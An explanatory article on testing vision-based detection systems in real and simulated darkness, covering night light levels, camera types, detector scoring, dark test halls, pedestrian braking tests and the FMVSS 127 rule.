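# Testing AI vision systems in simulated night and low light before deployment

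## Night light, cameras and the software that reads the images

A perception system is a sensor together with the software that finds and labels objects in its images. Cars use these systems to brake for pedestrians, and rescue drones use them to search for missing people. Armed forces use them for automatic target recognition, in which software finds and classifies objects such as vehicles, usually for a person to confirm. The software's central part is a detector, a trained model that marks objects in an image and gives each one a label and a confidence score. A detector that works by day may fail at night, so testers have to judge that risk before the system goes into service. They do part of this work in simulated darkness, using blacked-out halls, unlit test tracks, and software that calculates what a camera would record under moonlight or cloud.

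The alternative is to wait for real nights with the right conditions, which testers cannot arrange. The moon's phases take 29.5 days to repeat, and the weather is irregular. Around Berlin, twilight lasts all night from mid-May to the end of July, so the darkest conditions do not occur for more than two months. For *Using all-sky differential photometry to investigate how nocturnal clouds darken the night*, Jechow, Hölker and Kyba (2018) needed a clear night next to an overcast one, at a dark site, with no moon. They got one such pair in Germany and one in South Africa, and noted how rare the opportunity was. A system's operating envelope, the range of light, weather, distance and targets within which its makers intend it to work, can contain hundreds of such combinations.

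Daytime results are a poor substitute for testing at night. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. The equipped cars had 27% lower pedestrian crash rates over all light conditions, but no advantage at night on roads without streetlights. The technology has improved since. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade outlet, reported that in track tests by the motoring association AAA, night-time avoidance of a robotic pedestrian rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Few people would think to look for some of the remaining night failures. Clothing that makes pedestrians conspicuous to human drivers may hide them from automatic braking, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash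 prevention sensors* (2025).

### How much light a night gives

Illuminance is the light falling on a surface, weighted for the human eye's sensitivity and measured in lux. Full sunshine gives about 100,000 lux. Commonly used figures for night are about 0.25 lux under a full moon, 0.01 under a quarter moon (when half the disc is lit), 0.002 under a clear sky with no moon and 0.0001 under an overcast sky with no moon. By these figures, a night with a full moon is 2,500 times brighter than an overcast night with no moon.

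Measurements support the overall scale better than its individual figures. Kyba, Mohar and Posch (2017), in *How bright is moonlight?*, recorded 0.26 lux at a site 49 km from Vienna under an exceptionally close full moon, and calculated a maximum of roughly 0.32 lux for a moon directly overhead. Most full moons at middle latitudes give between 0.05 and 0.2 lux, so "full moon, 0.25 lux" in a test report describes an unusually bright night. Kyba and colleagues also found biology papers that put the full moon at 2 lux, about ten times too high. The overcast figure is less well supported. It comes from a decades-old survey that, as Jechow and colleagues point out, estimated the effect of cloud at night instead of measuring it. Their own data suggest an upper limit of 0.00034 lux for an overcast night free of artificial light, and they expect more remote places to be darker. For clear moonless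 skies they cite 0.0006 to 0.0009 lux, less than half the usual figure.

A half-lit moon gives only about 8% of the light of a full one, because sunlight then strikes the lunar surface at a slant and casts shadows across it. The light reaching level ground also varies with the sine of the moon's angle above the horizon, and summer full moons stay low. The full moon of August 2017 rose only 26.5 degrees above the horizon near Vienna and was also farther from the Earth. By the formula that Kyba and colleagues give, it delivered about 0.115 lux before any loss in the air, less than half of what they had measured in November. The moon that gave 0.26 lux on level ground gave 0.30 lux on a surface turned to face it, so the side of a parked truck can receive more or less light than a meter lying flat next to it measures.

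Cloud blocks light from the moon and stars, and it reflects light from the ground back down. At a remote site, hardly any light comes up from the ground, so cloud darkens the night. At a lake 75 km north of Berlin, Jechow and colleagues measured 0.0011 lux on a clear night and 0.00068 lux on the overcast night that followed. Near a city, cloud reflects more light than it blocks, so it brightens the night. Light meters in the centres of Berlin and Plymouth have recorded overcast skies more than 16 times brighter than clear ones, and a typical overcast evening in Vienna gives about 0.14 lux, comparable to the light of a full moon. Both effects can occur at one spot. At the South African site, cloud darkened the sky near the horizon elevenfold on the side away from the nearest town, which has about 9,000 people, and brightened it more than sixfold on the side towards the town, so the light reaching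 a camera there depended on which way it pointed.

The colour of night light changes along with its brightness. Moonlight is reflected sunlight, and when the moon is low, its light passes through more air, which removes blue light first. With no moon, much of the light is airglow, a faint emission from oxygen, sodium and hydroxyl high in the atmosphere. Street lamps add their own colours. When clouds moved over the German lake, the colour temperature of the sky overhead fell from 4,700 to 3,400 kelvin, making it redder.

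Lux readings do not indicate how much light there is beyond the red end of the spectrum. In *Night-Sky Radiant Sterance from 450 to 2000 Nanometers*, Vatsia, Stich and Dunlap (1972) measured the night sky at dark sites in Virginia, North Carolina, Panama and Quebec, with spectrometers carried in a US Army van. (Radiant sterance is an old name for radiance, the light leaving a surface or a patch of sky in a given direction.) They found that moonlight is far brighter than every other source in the visible range but adds relatively little at wavelengths longer than 1,400 nanometres. Clouds caused the largest changes, and thin or scattered cloud could dim some wavelengths while brightening others.

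### Four kinds of camera

An ordinary digital camera detects light with a silicon chip. When photons reach a pixel, they free electrons, and the camera's circuits measure the charge that builds up during the exposure. Silicon responds to visible light and to near-infrared light up to a wavelength of about 1 micrometre. Wiley, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of reflective band (Vis, NIR, SWIR, eSWIR) performance in daytime reduced illumination conditions*, say that lower noise and higher efficiency have made silicon chips usable in low light without an amplifying tube in front. Silicon cameras still need light to fall on the scene, from the moon, a town or a lamp such as a headlight.

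An image intensifier is a tube that amplifies light. Photons hit a coated surface that releases electrons, a plate of microscopic channels multiplies the electrons, and a phosphor screen converts them into visible light. Tubes of the 1960s amplified light about a thousandfold and needed moonlight to work well. Current ones amplify it 30,000 to 50,000 times and can work by starlight. The tube amplifies random variation in the arriving photons by the same factor, so the picture still gets grainier as the night gets darker. Bright points cause halos, and according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, too much light can saturate the tube until no scene detail remains. Before a detector can use the image, a digital camera has to film the screen, which adds its own blur and noise.

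Short-wave infrared cameras use chips of indium gallium arsenide, sensitive from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 micrometres. Airglow is strong in this band, at five to seven times the illumination of starlight according to Tech Briefs, so these cameras depend much less on the moon, though they depend more on cloud. Krieg (2021), in *Influence of moon and clouds on night illumination in two different spectral ranges*, logged visible and short-wave infrared light over many nights on a proving ground south-east of Berlin. He cites the old American spectra, in which visible light differs roughly a hundredfold between no moon and full moon, and short-wave infrared by a factor of about two. In his own measurements on moonless nights, visible light varied by a factor of 13 and infrared by about 300. As cloud cover grew on those nights, visible light rose slightly and infrared fell, so a lux meter can show more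 light while a short-wave infrared camera is getting less. The chips have also tended to be noisier than silicon. MacDougal, Geske and colleagues (2011), in *Short-wavelength infrared imaging using low dark current InGaAs detector arrays*, reduced the error of each reading from 95 electrons to 57, while a good silicon chip today has an error of one or two. Newer infrared chips have narrowed the difference, and Wiley and colleagues describe the newer chips' low-light performance as comparable with silicon's.

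Thermal cameras record the radiation that objects give off because they are warm, at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 14 micrometres. They work without moonlight, which is a large part of their appeal to armed forces because, as Optics & Photonics News notes, much surveillance and targeting takes place in the dark. They rely on differences in temperature, so a truck whose engine has been off for hours can be hard to distinguish from the ground around it, and lettering or paint mostly disappears. Because dimming the lamps in a test hall does not affect a thermal image, a simulated night for these cameras has to reproduce the right temperatures. Most of the questions about moonlight concern the other three sensors.

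### A photon budget for one pixel

A short calculation shows how little a silicon camera has to work with. The number of electrons that one pixel collects in one exposure is approximately

electrons = E × r × T / (4N²) × 4.09×10¹⁵ × A × t × Q

E is the illuminance on the target in lux, and r is the fraction of light the target reflects. T is the fraction the lens transmits, and N is the lens's f-number, its focal length divided by the width of its opening. Together, these four terms give the illuminance on the chip. The constant 4.09×10¹⁵ converts lux into photons per square metre per second. A is the area of the pixel, t is the exposure time, and Q is the quantum efficiency, the share of photons that free an electron.

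Under a full moon that provides 0.25 lux, a target that reflects 30% of the light produces an illuminance of 0.0086 lux on the sensor if the lens transmits 90% of the light and has an f-number of 1.4. A pixel 3 micrometres wide then receives 10 or 11 photons in a 1/30-second exposure and, with a quantum efficiency of 0.7, converts them into about 7 electrons.

Two kinds of noise affect that count. Shot noise occurs because photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 7 electrons on average might collect 4 in one frame and 10 in another. Its size is the square root of the average count. Read noise is the error the camera's circuits add each time they measure the charge, here 1.5 electrons. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 7.4 / √(7.4 + 1.5²), or about 2.4. The same camera gives the following results on darker and brighter nights.

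| Light on the target | Lux | Electrons per pixel per frame | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit street | 10 | 300 | 17 |
| Bright full moon | 0.25 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary full moon, middle latitudes | 0.1 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Quarter moon | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clear, no moon | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Overcast, no moon | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Under overcast starlight, a pixel would collect about one electron every 11 seconds of video. The main kind of noise also changes as the light dims. Under a full moon, most of it is shot noise, which comes from the light itself, and under a quarter moon, most of it is read noise, which comes from the chip. Turning down the brightness of a daytime picture doesn't reproduce the noise of either condition.

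Detection is harder than it appears from the table, because a detector needs contrast between the target and its background. If the target reflects 0.3 of the moonlight and the ground 0.2, their pixels hold about 7.4 and 4.9 electrons. The difference of 2.5 is smaller than the combined noise of about 4, so a single pixel is not enough to distinguish the target from the ground. A target that covers 400 pixels can still stand out clearly, because averaging over them reduces the noise twentyfold. At twice the distance, the target covers only 100 pixels, and averaging reduces the noise only tenfold. The darker the scene, the closer a target must be to be detected, so a statement that a system "works at 0.01 lux" means little without a distance and a target size. Engineers can recover some signal with a wider lens, larger pixels or a longer exposure, but these respectively add weight, reduce resolution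 and increase motion blur.

The formula simplifies by treating all light as green, at the 555 nanometres where the eye is most sensitive. Lux does not measure near-infrared light, to which silicon responds, so a camera without an infrared-blocking filter can collect considerably more electrons than the table gives. Colour filters over the pixels lower the count. Two lamps with equal lux readings can also give a camera different images if their spectra differ, so testers in a dark hall have to calibrate the lamps' spectrum as well as their brightness.

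### Scoring the detector

A detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The tester picks a threshold, discards the boxes that score below it, and compares the rest with boxes that people have drawn on the same images. Under a common rule, two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the area they cover together.

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real objects that the detector found. Precision is the share of the boxes it drew that were right. The false alarm rate is the number of wrong boxes per image, per hour or per square kilometre searched. In *ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of software for wildlife cameras, the best configuration found 686 animals in 806 daytime images, missed 412 and raised 23 false alarms. Its recall was therefore 62% (686 of 1,098) and its precision 97% (686 of 709). It raised about one false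 alarm per 35 images, which is negligible for a biologist sorting photographs, but on video at 30 frames a second the same rate would mean almost one false alarm every second.

A detector's confidence score ranks its detection boxes, but it can be read as the probability that a box is correct only if someone has checked it against outcomes. In a night street scene in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one model's false detections had low scores, so a higher threshold would have removed them. But real objects can also score low in the dark, and a threshold chosen in daylight then discards them.

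Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. AP50 uses the half-overlap rule for a match, and mAP50 is the mean AP50 over several object classes. Published night losses are often relative, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.27 would be a loss of 55%. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors trained on clear daytime scenes lost between 54% and 63% of their clear-weather mAP50 at night. Night was the worst condition tested; one of the models lost about 24% in rain and the same in snow.

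Such losses depend heavily on the detector, so light level alone is a limited predictor of them. *AegisBench* (2026) applied artificial darkening to aerial search-and-rescue images. At the mildest setting, one detector still found 45% of the people and another found none, so the images still contained information that the second detector could not use. Training also affects the result. On the real night images of *DarkDriving* (2026), a general-purpose detector reached an AP50 of 0.316, while the same type of detector reached 0.166 after further training on that dataset's daytime images. Design can reduce the loss. *ILLRAW* (2026) feeds the detector raw sensor data instead of a processed image, and the detector lost only 3.8 points of AP (on a scale of 100) between overexposed and dark images.

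Detectors do not always score worse at night, either. The wildlife detector in *ShadowWolf* generally did better on the 334 night images than on the daytime ones. In the daytime images, people had labelled distant wolves that the software could not detect. At night the labellers presumably could not see that far, so the software had fewer labelled wolves to miss. Night scores therefore depend on who labelled the images and how they did it.

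### Three kinds of test, three positions

Testers apply these measures at different stages of a system's life. A component test examines one part alone, such as a camera's noise at 0.01 lux or a detector's recall on stored images. In a developmental test, engineers run the assembled system against its specification under controlled conditions, while they can still change the design. In an operational test, the intended users run the whole system under realistic conditions, so the results also reflect their mistakes, workload and trust in the system. A good score at one stage does not guarantee a good score at the next. A camera can meet its noise limit and still produce images that the detector cannot use, and operators may stop checking alarms even when the detector has high recall.

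Testers can simulate darkness at any of these stages, but evaluators disagree about how much weight to give simulated tests. Some think calibrated physical darkness is the best test, because a real sensor receives real photons at a level the tester can set and repeat. Others favour computed darkness, because software can cover far more combinations of moon, cloud, distance and target than any hall or track could stage. A third group counts only outdoor trials at night, because they think the failures that matter come from conditions nobody thought to simulate.

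## The case for calibrated dark halls and night test tracks

Testers who favour physical simulation point out that it uses a real camera. A calibrated dark facility is a blacked-out room or hall whose lamps reproduce measured levels and colours of night light. That light passes through the camera's own lens to its sensor, the circuits add their usual read noise, and the camera's software sets the exposure and compresses the picture as it would outdoors. Nobody has to model these steps, which is a large advantage when the manufacturer keeps its image processing secret. The camera also produces effects that an engineer calculating an image might leave out because nobody has noticed them yet.

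The light in a hall also stays the same from one test to the next. At the German lake where Jechow and colleagues measured, an overcast night gave 38% less light than the clear night before it, so a camera tested on the clear night would have had an advantage over one tested on the overcast night. In a hall, engineers can test competing cameras a week apart under the same light, or one camera before and after a software update, and attribute any difference to the camera or the update. They can also change one condition at a time, whereas a passing cloud changes the light's brightness, colour and direction together.

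Tests under controlled lighting can reveal a lot about automatic braking at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing at night. They varied the average road lighting (0, 10 or 20 lux) and the mannequin's clothing (black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints). The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 runs.

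More light did not help the cars evenly. With the mannequin in black and the headlights on low beam, the Mazda cut its speed by 30% on an unlit road, by 31% at 10 lux and by 84% at 20 lux. With the mannequin in white, it slowed by about 34% whatever the lighting. The Honda did not slow for black clothing on the unlit road. With the road lighting on, it slowed for black or white clothing, but it never slowed for the jacket or the strips. The Mazda did not slow for the strips either, although strips in this arrangement help human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey ran each combination at most three times per car and did no significance tests, so the small differences mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation when a car fails to respond to one outfit in every run, at every light level.

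The experiment also shows how many runs physical tests can require. Two crossing directions, three light levels and four outfits make 24 combinations, and the researchers added two more with high beams. A fourth light level would have meant up to 24 extra runs for each car.

### Halls built for night-vision equipment

The UK Ministry of Defence owns one of the larger dark facilities, and the defence company QinetiQ runs it. According to QinetiQ's *Night Vision Systems Test House*, it is a hardened aircraft shelter measuring 36 by 22 by 8 metres, big enough for a helicopter or a fast jet. Staff can shut out all external light and then use a projector called NightSky to reproduce the spectrum of overcast starlight and other dim conditions. A lamp called Apex Moon reproduces a range of moonlit skies, and another, Horizon Moon, imitates a moon low in the sky. The low moon needs its own lamp because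 its light is nearly horizontal, so it hits upright surfaces directly and casts long shadows.

QinetiQ says the hall's light ranges from 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ for overcast starlight to "15.0 x 10E-2" for a full moon, both in "NVIS Radiance". NVIS (night vision imaging system) radiance is weighted for the sensitivity of night-vision goggles, much as lux is weighted for the eye. Neither figure has a unit. The second exponent is also ambiguous, because on a calculator 10E-2 means 10 × 10⁻², or ten times 10⁻². An engineer can't safely convert these figures into lux, or even work out how much brighter the hall's full moon is than its starlight. To test a detector there, the engineer would have to measure the light again, weighted for the camera in question.

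The hall's listed uses concern pilots and their equipment. Staff measure how far a person can see through night-vision goggles, look for reflections, and check aircraft lighting against MIL-STD-3009, the American military standard for lights that do not interfere with the goggles. They also test thermal cameras. QinetiQ's *EO and IR testing* lists infrared target panels, a blackbody source (a surface kept at a known temperature) and a collimator, which makes a nearby target appear far away. Staff can use this equipment to measure the smallest temperature difference a camera can detect or resolve.

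Australia's Defence Science and Technology (DST) Group has a smaller counterpart, nicknamed the moon simulator. Its researchers designed and calibrated the lights to match the radiance that a night-vision device would receive at different phases of the moon, according to DST Group's *Improving visual performance for the warfighter* (2017). They assess the devices and the eyesight of the people looking through them. In one project, they looked for aircraft navigation lights that civilian pilots could see but that wouldn't disrupt Army pilots' goggles. In another, they studied why pilots' eyes tire.

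Both facilities are for testing night-vision equipment and the people who use it, and neither organisation reports testing a detector there. They are good evidence that engineers can reproduce night light at known levels, in the British case around a whole aircraft, but they don't yet show how well a detector's score in such a hall predicts its score outside. Lamps matched to goggles may also be unsuitable for other sensors, such as short-wave infrared cameras, which record wavelengths that goggles do not amplify.

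### Running a test in the dark

Testing a perception system in a dark hall first requires controlling stray light, because almost any lamp matters at these light levels. An indicator light with an intensity of one thousandth of a candela gives about 0.0001 lux at 3 metres, which is the figure commonly used for a moonless, overcast night sky. Testers have to cover such lights, move or shield their screens, and take a reading with every lamp in the hall turned off. Dark, matt walls also help, because pale walls would reflect light into shadows that stay black outdoors.

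The testers then set the level and the spectrum of the light. They cannot just turn down the current to a filament lamp, because the filament cools and its light becomes redder. In *Facility for spectral radiance calibration at low light level*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead used a light source, a precision aperture and a white diffuser. A smaller aperture lets through less light of the same colour. The spectrum stayed unchanged over a thousandfold range of brightness and roughly unchanged over a millionfold range. They built the apparatus to calibrate spectroradiometers, which measure radiance at each wavelength, and achieved an uncertainty of about 1% at night-time levels. Measuring the lamps is therefore not the main source of error in a well-equipped hall, at least for visible light. The 1% figure covers only wavelengths from 380 to 780 nanometres, and a silicon camera without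 an infrared filter responds well beyond that range.

The testers then place the targets at surveyed positions and measure the light on each target as well as on the floor. Distance is the hall's main limitation. The longest straight line in the British shelter, from a bottom corner to the opposite top one, is 43 metres. That is long enough to test a car's view of a pedestrian at town speeds, but much too short to test a drone's view of a truck. A one-tenth scale model at 40 metres covers as many pixels as the real truck at 400 metres, but the lens has to focus closer and the light passes through 360 metres less haze.

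Along with the light level, testers record the camera's exposure time, gain, aperture, frame rate, noise reduction and software version. An automatic camera may lengthen its exposure as the hall gets darker, and without a record the testers could mistake the resulting motion blur for a failure of the detector. They also record the chip's temperature, because a warm chip is noisier, and take a set of dark frames with the lens cap on to capture only the camera's own signal.

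In the main measurement, the testers lower the light in steps, perhaps halving it each time, and record many frames at every step while keeping everything else fixed. They score the detector against the positions where they put the targets, so nobody has to draw boxes on images too dark to label reliably. This avoids the problem with *ShadowWolf*, where the number of animals to find depended on what the labellers could see. Repeating the measurement without targets gives the false alarm rate. Plotting recall against illuminance for a given target and distance shows where performance starts to fall and how steeply. The Mazda's jump between 10 and 20 lux would appear as a steep change in such a curve, and finer steps would show where in that range it occurs.

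Finally, the testers switch everything off, recalibrate the lamps and repeat the sweep on another day. If the same camera scores 70% one day and 73% the next, a rival camera's two-point lead is too small to show that the rival is better.

### A calibrated dataset

Researchers have applied much of this procedure outside a dark hall. In *DarkVision*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a filter inside the camera to create darkness. A splitter between the lens and the chip divided the light into two equal halves. One half went straight to one side of the chip, and the other reached the opposite side through a grey filter that let through 3.2%, 1.6%, 0.8%, 0.4% or 0.2% of the light. Each exposure therefore gave a dark image and a bright image of the same scene at the same instant. The team photographed 900 still scenes containing 15 kinds of object and filmed 32 scenes with moving people, cars,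 bicycles and motorbikes. They recorded all the scenes at all five filter levels with three cameras of different grades, keeping the exposure at 33 milliseconds.

To work out how much light the dark images represented, Zhang and colleagues placed each sensor in front of a large, even light panel and varied the light between 0 and 2 lux. They took 20 images at each setting and plotted the average pixel value against the illuminance. The panel went down to 0.00001 lux, but at 0.001 lux the cameras' output was already close to their output in complete darkness. The researchers also averaged 100 frames taken with the lens cap on and subtracted this average from their images. Anyone using the dataset can estimate from these curves how many photons a given image contains, whereas most earlier collections of dark images gave only a vague idea of the light level.

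The bright twins solve the labelling problem differently from surveyed targets. Annotators draw boxes on the bright image, and the boxes carry over to the dark one because the two line up. For still scenes, one set of labels serves all five light levels, so a fall in the detector's score between levels comes from the loss of light alone. The comparison is less exact for the videos because the team filmed the levels one after another and the traffic changed in between.

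DarkVision is less dark than its filters suggest, because its scenes had about 100 to 2,000 lux of light, from noon to dusk, and most images averaged 20 to 240 photons per pixel. The pixel in the earlier photon budget receives 10 or 11 under a bright full moon and about 420 on a well-lit street. Most of the dataset falls between those two conditions, and none of it reproduces the shadows, lamps and glare of a real night. It carefully tests how detectors perform with too few photons, which is only one of the problems they face after dark. The newer ILLRAW and DarkDriving add overexposed images and real nights.

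### Adding fog and movement

Capturing a clear image is harder from a moving car or drone in bad weather than from a still camera in clean air. Fog chambers let engineers test sensors in such weather. NASA engineers tested sensors for air taxis in a chamber at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, a concrete corridor 180 feet (55 metres) long with plastic sheeting on the walls. NASA's *Building Future Air Taxis to See Through the Fog* reports that 64 ceiling sprinklers sprayed salt water and a laser measured the density of the fog. Keeping the droplets the right size is difficult because they tend either to grow by taking up water from the air or to evaporate.

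The engineers put visible-light cameras, infrared cameras and laser scanners at one end of the chamber and a drone's frame at the other, and measured how well each sensor detected the drone through different levels of fog. A team member walked through the chamber as a test pedestrian. They also used a backlit panel with slots of decreasing size as an eye chart for the cameras. A string of bulbs along the ceiling kept the lighting constant, so the tests isolated the effect of fog from that of darkness. Fog and darkness together matter for cars because their headlamps light up the fog in front of them. A chamber of this type could reproduce those conditions with its ceiling lights off, and repeat them with the same fog for the next car.

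Movement blurs images more at night because cameras need longer exposures. Suppose a camera has 2,000 pixels across a 40-degree view and turns at 10 degrees per second. In a 1/30-second exposure, the image shifts by about 17 pixels, roughly half the width of a person standing 40 metres away. A motion rig can repeat the same turn for every camera under test. Hochron (2026) reports in *Lakehurst test team finds temporary home for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle technology* that the US Navy has set one up at Lakehurst, New Jersey. Cables move a dolly through the air, as they do for cameras over sports fields, and a drone's control system steers the dolly as if it were the aircraft. The Navy wants to test control systems before there is an airframe that could crash. Hochron mentions no tests in the dark, so the rig's use for night vision is only a possibility. Its designers were still improving its smoothness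 and positional accuracy in January 2026, and a night test would depend on both, because any shake in the rig would add blur that the real drone might not have.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

Car-safety bodies have done far more physical night testing of perception systems than the defence laboratories have published. They test outdoors after dark on closed tracks, where they control the lamps, the dummy and the car. Moonlight matters less in these tests than in drone operations, because most of the useful light comes from headlamps and street lamps. The tests score the whole system, from camera to brakes, so testers cannot tell from a poor score whether the detector missed the dummy or the software reacted too late.

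The American programme is simpler. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes tests in which an adult dummy with moving legs crosses the road in the dark, or stands near the edge of the lane facing away from the car. Testers make three runs at each speed and award points for the average reduction in speed. At 37 mph, they also award points for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact. They test with both low and high beams and adjust the score if the car switches its high beams automatically. Until 2024, IIHS also tested adult dummies by day and published separate ratings. It now runs the adult tests only in the dark, except for cars that rely on radar alone, which it may test by day because light does not affect radar.

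Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, uses more combinations. The settings below come from the American procedure and from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

| Night test | Dummy | Car's speed | Street lamps | Headlamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, crossing | Adult walking | 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h) | Not specified ("dark conditions") | Low and high beam |
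| IIHS, in the lane | Adult standing still | 25 and 37 mph (40 and 60 km/h) | Not specified ("dark conditions") | Low and high beam |
| Euro NCAP, crossing | Adult at 5 or 8 km/h, or child at 5 km/h from behind parked cars | 10 to 60 km/h | On | Low beam |
| Euro NCAP, along the road | Adult walking ahead at 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h for braking, 50 to 80 km/h for warnings | Off | Low beam, or high beam if automatic high beams are standard |

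Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) bases the lighting for the crossing tests on EN 13201, the European standard for road lighting. Laboratories can buy the lamps as a kit, which gives a test track controlled lighting, roughly as the projector and artificial moons do for the British hall. The kit described in 4activeSystems' *4activeEQ-Light System* (2024) has seven LED lamps on tripods up to 5 metres high, weighs 520 kilograms and includes a luxmeter for checking the light on the track.

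A track can repeat an event within tight tolerances. Under the Euro NCAP rules, the car must start within 1 km/h of its set speed and stay within 5 centimetres of its line, and the dummy's speed may be off by only 0.2 km/h. Results still vary between laboratories, so Euro NCAP allows a further 2 km/h when it compares the measured impact speed with the one the manufacturer predicted.

For an adult walking out from the near side at night, the grid has six car speeds and five points of impact across the car's front, which makes 30 combinations. The manufacturer predicts the result of each, and the laboratory normally tests five at random. If a run falls short of the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more, and the car must pass both. Random selection makes exaggeration risky, but most of the results still come from the manufacturer's own simulations or claims. Night runs earn as many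 points as day runs in the four pedestrian scenarios that include both, but they account for only about 3.4 of the protocol's 60 points, excluding the robustness points that day and night share.

According to the lighting trade outlet Driving Vision News, street lamps lit every night test but one in earlier versions of Euro NCAP's tests, which made detection fairly simple, and the unlit test allowed high beams. Cars without automatic high beams as standard must now take that test on low beams. Manufacturers can also earn points for showing that their systems work against the glare of another car's headlamps, and at 1 lux in scenarios that Euro NCAP otherwise tests only by day. Euro NCAP is built around track tests, but for these conditions, and for rain, fog and unusual-looking pedestrians, it asks for data from real driving and makes track checks optional or leaves them out.

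Results have improved from a low start. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating in its first night tests, while more than half got a basic score or no credit. AAA measured an improvement, but its 2025 figure comes from a small sample of four sedans, all driven at 25 mph on one course, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*.

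Some of the improvement may be specific to the tests, because the repeatable conditions that make a track test fair also let manufacturers prepare for exactly those conditions. All these programmes use dummies built to a standard so that cameras and radar register them as people. Kidd and Spivey warn that such dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly, and they recommend testing with more kinds of clothing. Their results support this, since two of the three cars braked for a dummy in plain black but not for the same dummy in black with reflective strips.

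### The American standard, FMVSS 127

The ratings from IIHS and Euro NCAP put commercial pressure on carmakers. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks, would make night performance a legal condition of sale in the United States. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian and up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. They must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

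The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, immediately asked NHTSA to reconsider. It won only minor changes in November 2024 and went to court in January 2025. It argued that the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

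On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The announcement's title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the change is still a proposal open to 60 days of public comment. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency based its case partly on preliminary physical tests for its own rating programme, in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It published no failure rates with the announcement, so outsiders cannot yet judge how far the cars fall short in the dark.

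Safety campaigners draw the opposite conclusion from the same state of the technology. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. The group found it especially odd that the government was meanwhile speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

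## The case for computing the night: sensor models, rendered scenes and altered images

Physical test programmes already depend partly on software, since manufacturers simulate some of the results in Euro NCAP's night tests. A drone has to operate in far more combinations of conditions than those tests cover. Six phases of the moon, five kinds of cloud cover, eight distances, ten types of target and four viewing angles make 9,600 combinations. A team that tested 20 a night would need 480 nights, even if the moon and cloud were right every night. A computer can run them all in days and repeat them after each update to the detector.

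Some conditions cannot be tested physically, whatever the budget. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026), the American software company's summary of its talks at a US Navy workshop, says that collecting representative test data is often too expensive and sometimes ethically or practically impossible. Kitware also points out that evaluators have to check performance claims without access to the model or its training data. Software tests suit that situation because the evaluator only has to feed in images and record the boxes the model outputs.

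Software can also test a camera or vehicle that nobody has built yet. The US Army is developing a system for its planned XM30 combat vehicle that will recognise attacking drones. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Duality AI joins U.S. Army's XM30 programme to advance counter-drone AI technology*, the developers will use images from virtual sensors to refine the detector and compare sensor arrangements before the physical system is operational. They can't test in a dark hall until they have hardware, but they can change a simulated lens by editing one line in a settings file.

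### Predicting range without an image

The oldest method calculates how far away a person looking through a given device could recognise a target, without producing an image. In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist with the US Army, had observers look through image intensifiers at scale models of eight vehicles and a soldier. He also showed them patterns of black and white bars with the same contrast as the targets, and worked out how many of the finest visible bar pairs would fit across each target's smallest dimension. Observers needed about 1 pair to detect that something was there, 1.4 to tell which way it was facing, 4 to recognise the type of object and 6.4 to identify the model. At each of these numbers, which engineers call the Johnson criteria, an observer has roughly a 50% chance of success.

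To turn the criteria into a distance, an engineer needs the target's size, its contrast after losses in the air, and the finest bars the camera can resolve at that contrast and light level. If a camera has 2,000 pixels across a 40-degree view, each pixel covers 0.35 milliradians, and a bar pair needs at least two pixels. In good light, the camera can resolve one pair across the height of a 2-metre-high van at a distance of at most about 2,900 metres, four pairs at 720 metres and 6.4 pairs at 450 metres. In the dark, noise hides the finest bars, and if the camera can resolve only bars three times as wide, the recognition range falls from 720 to 240 metres.

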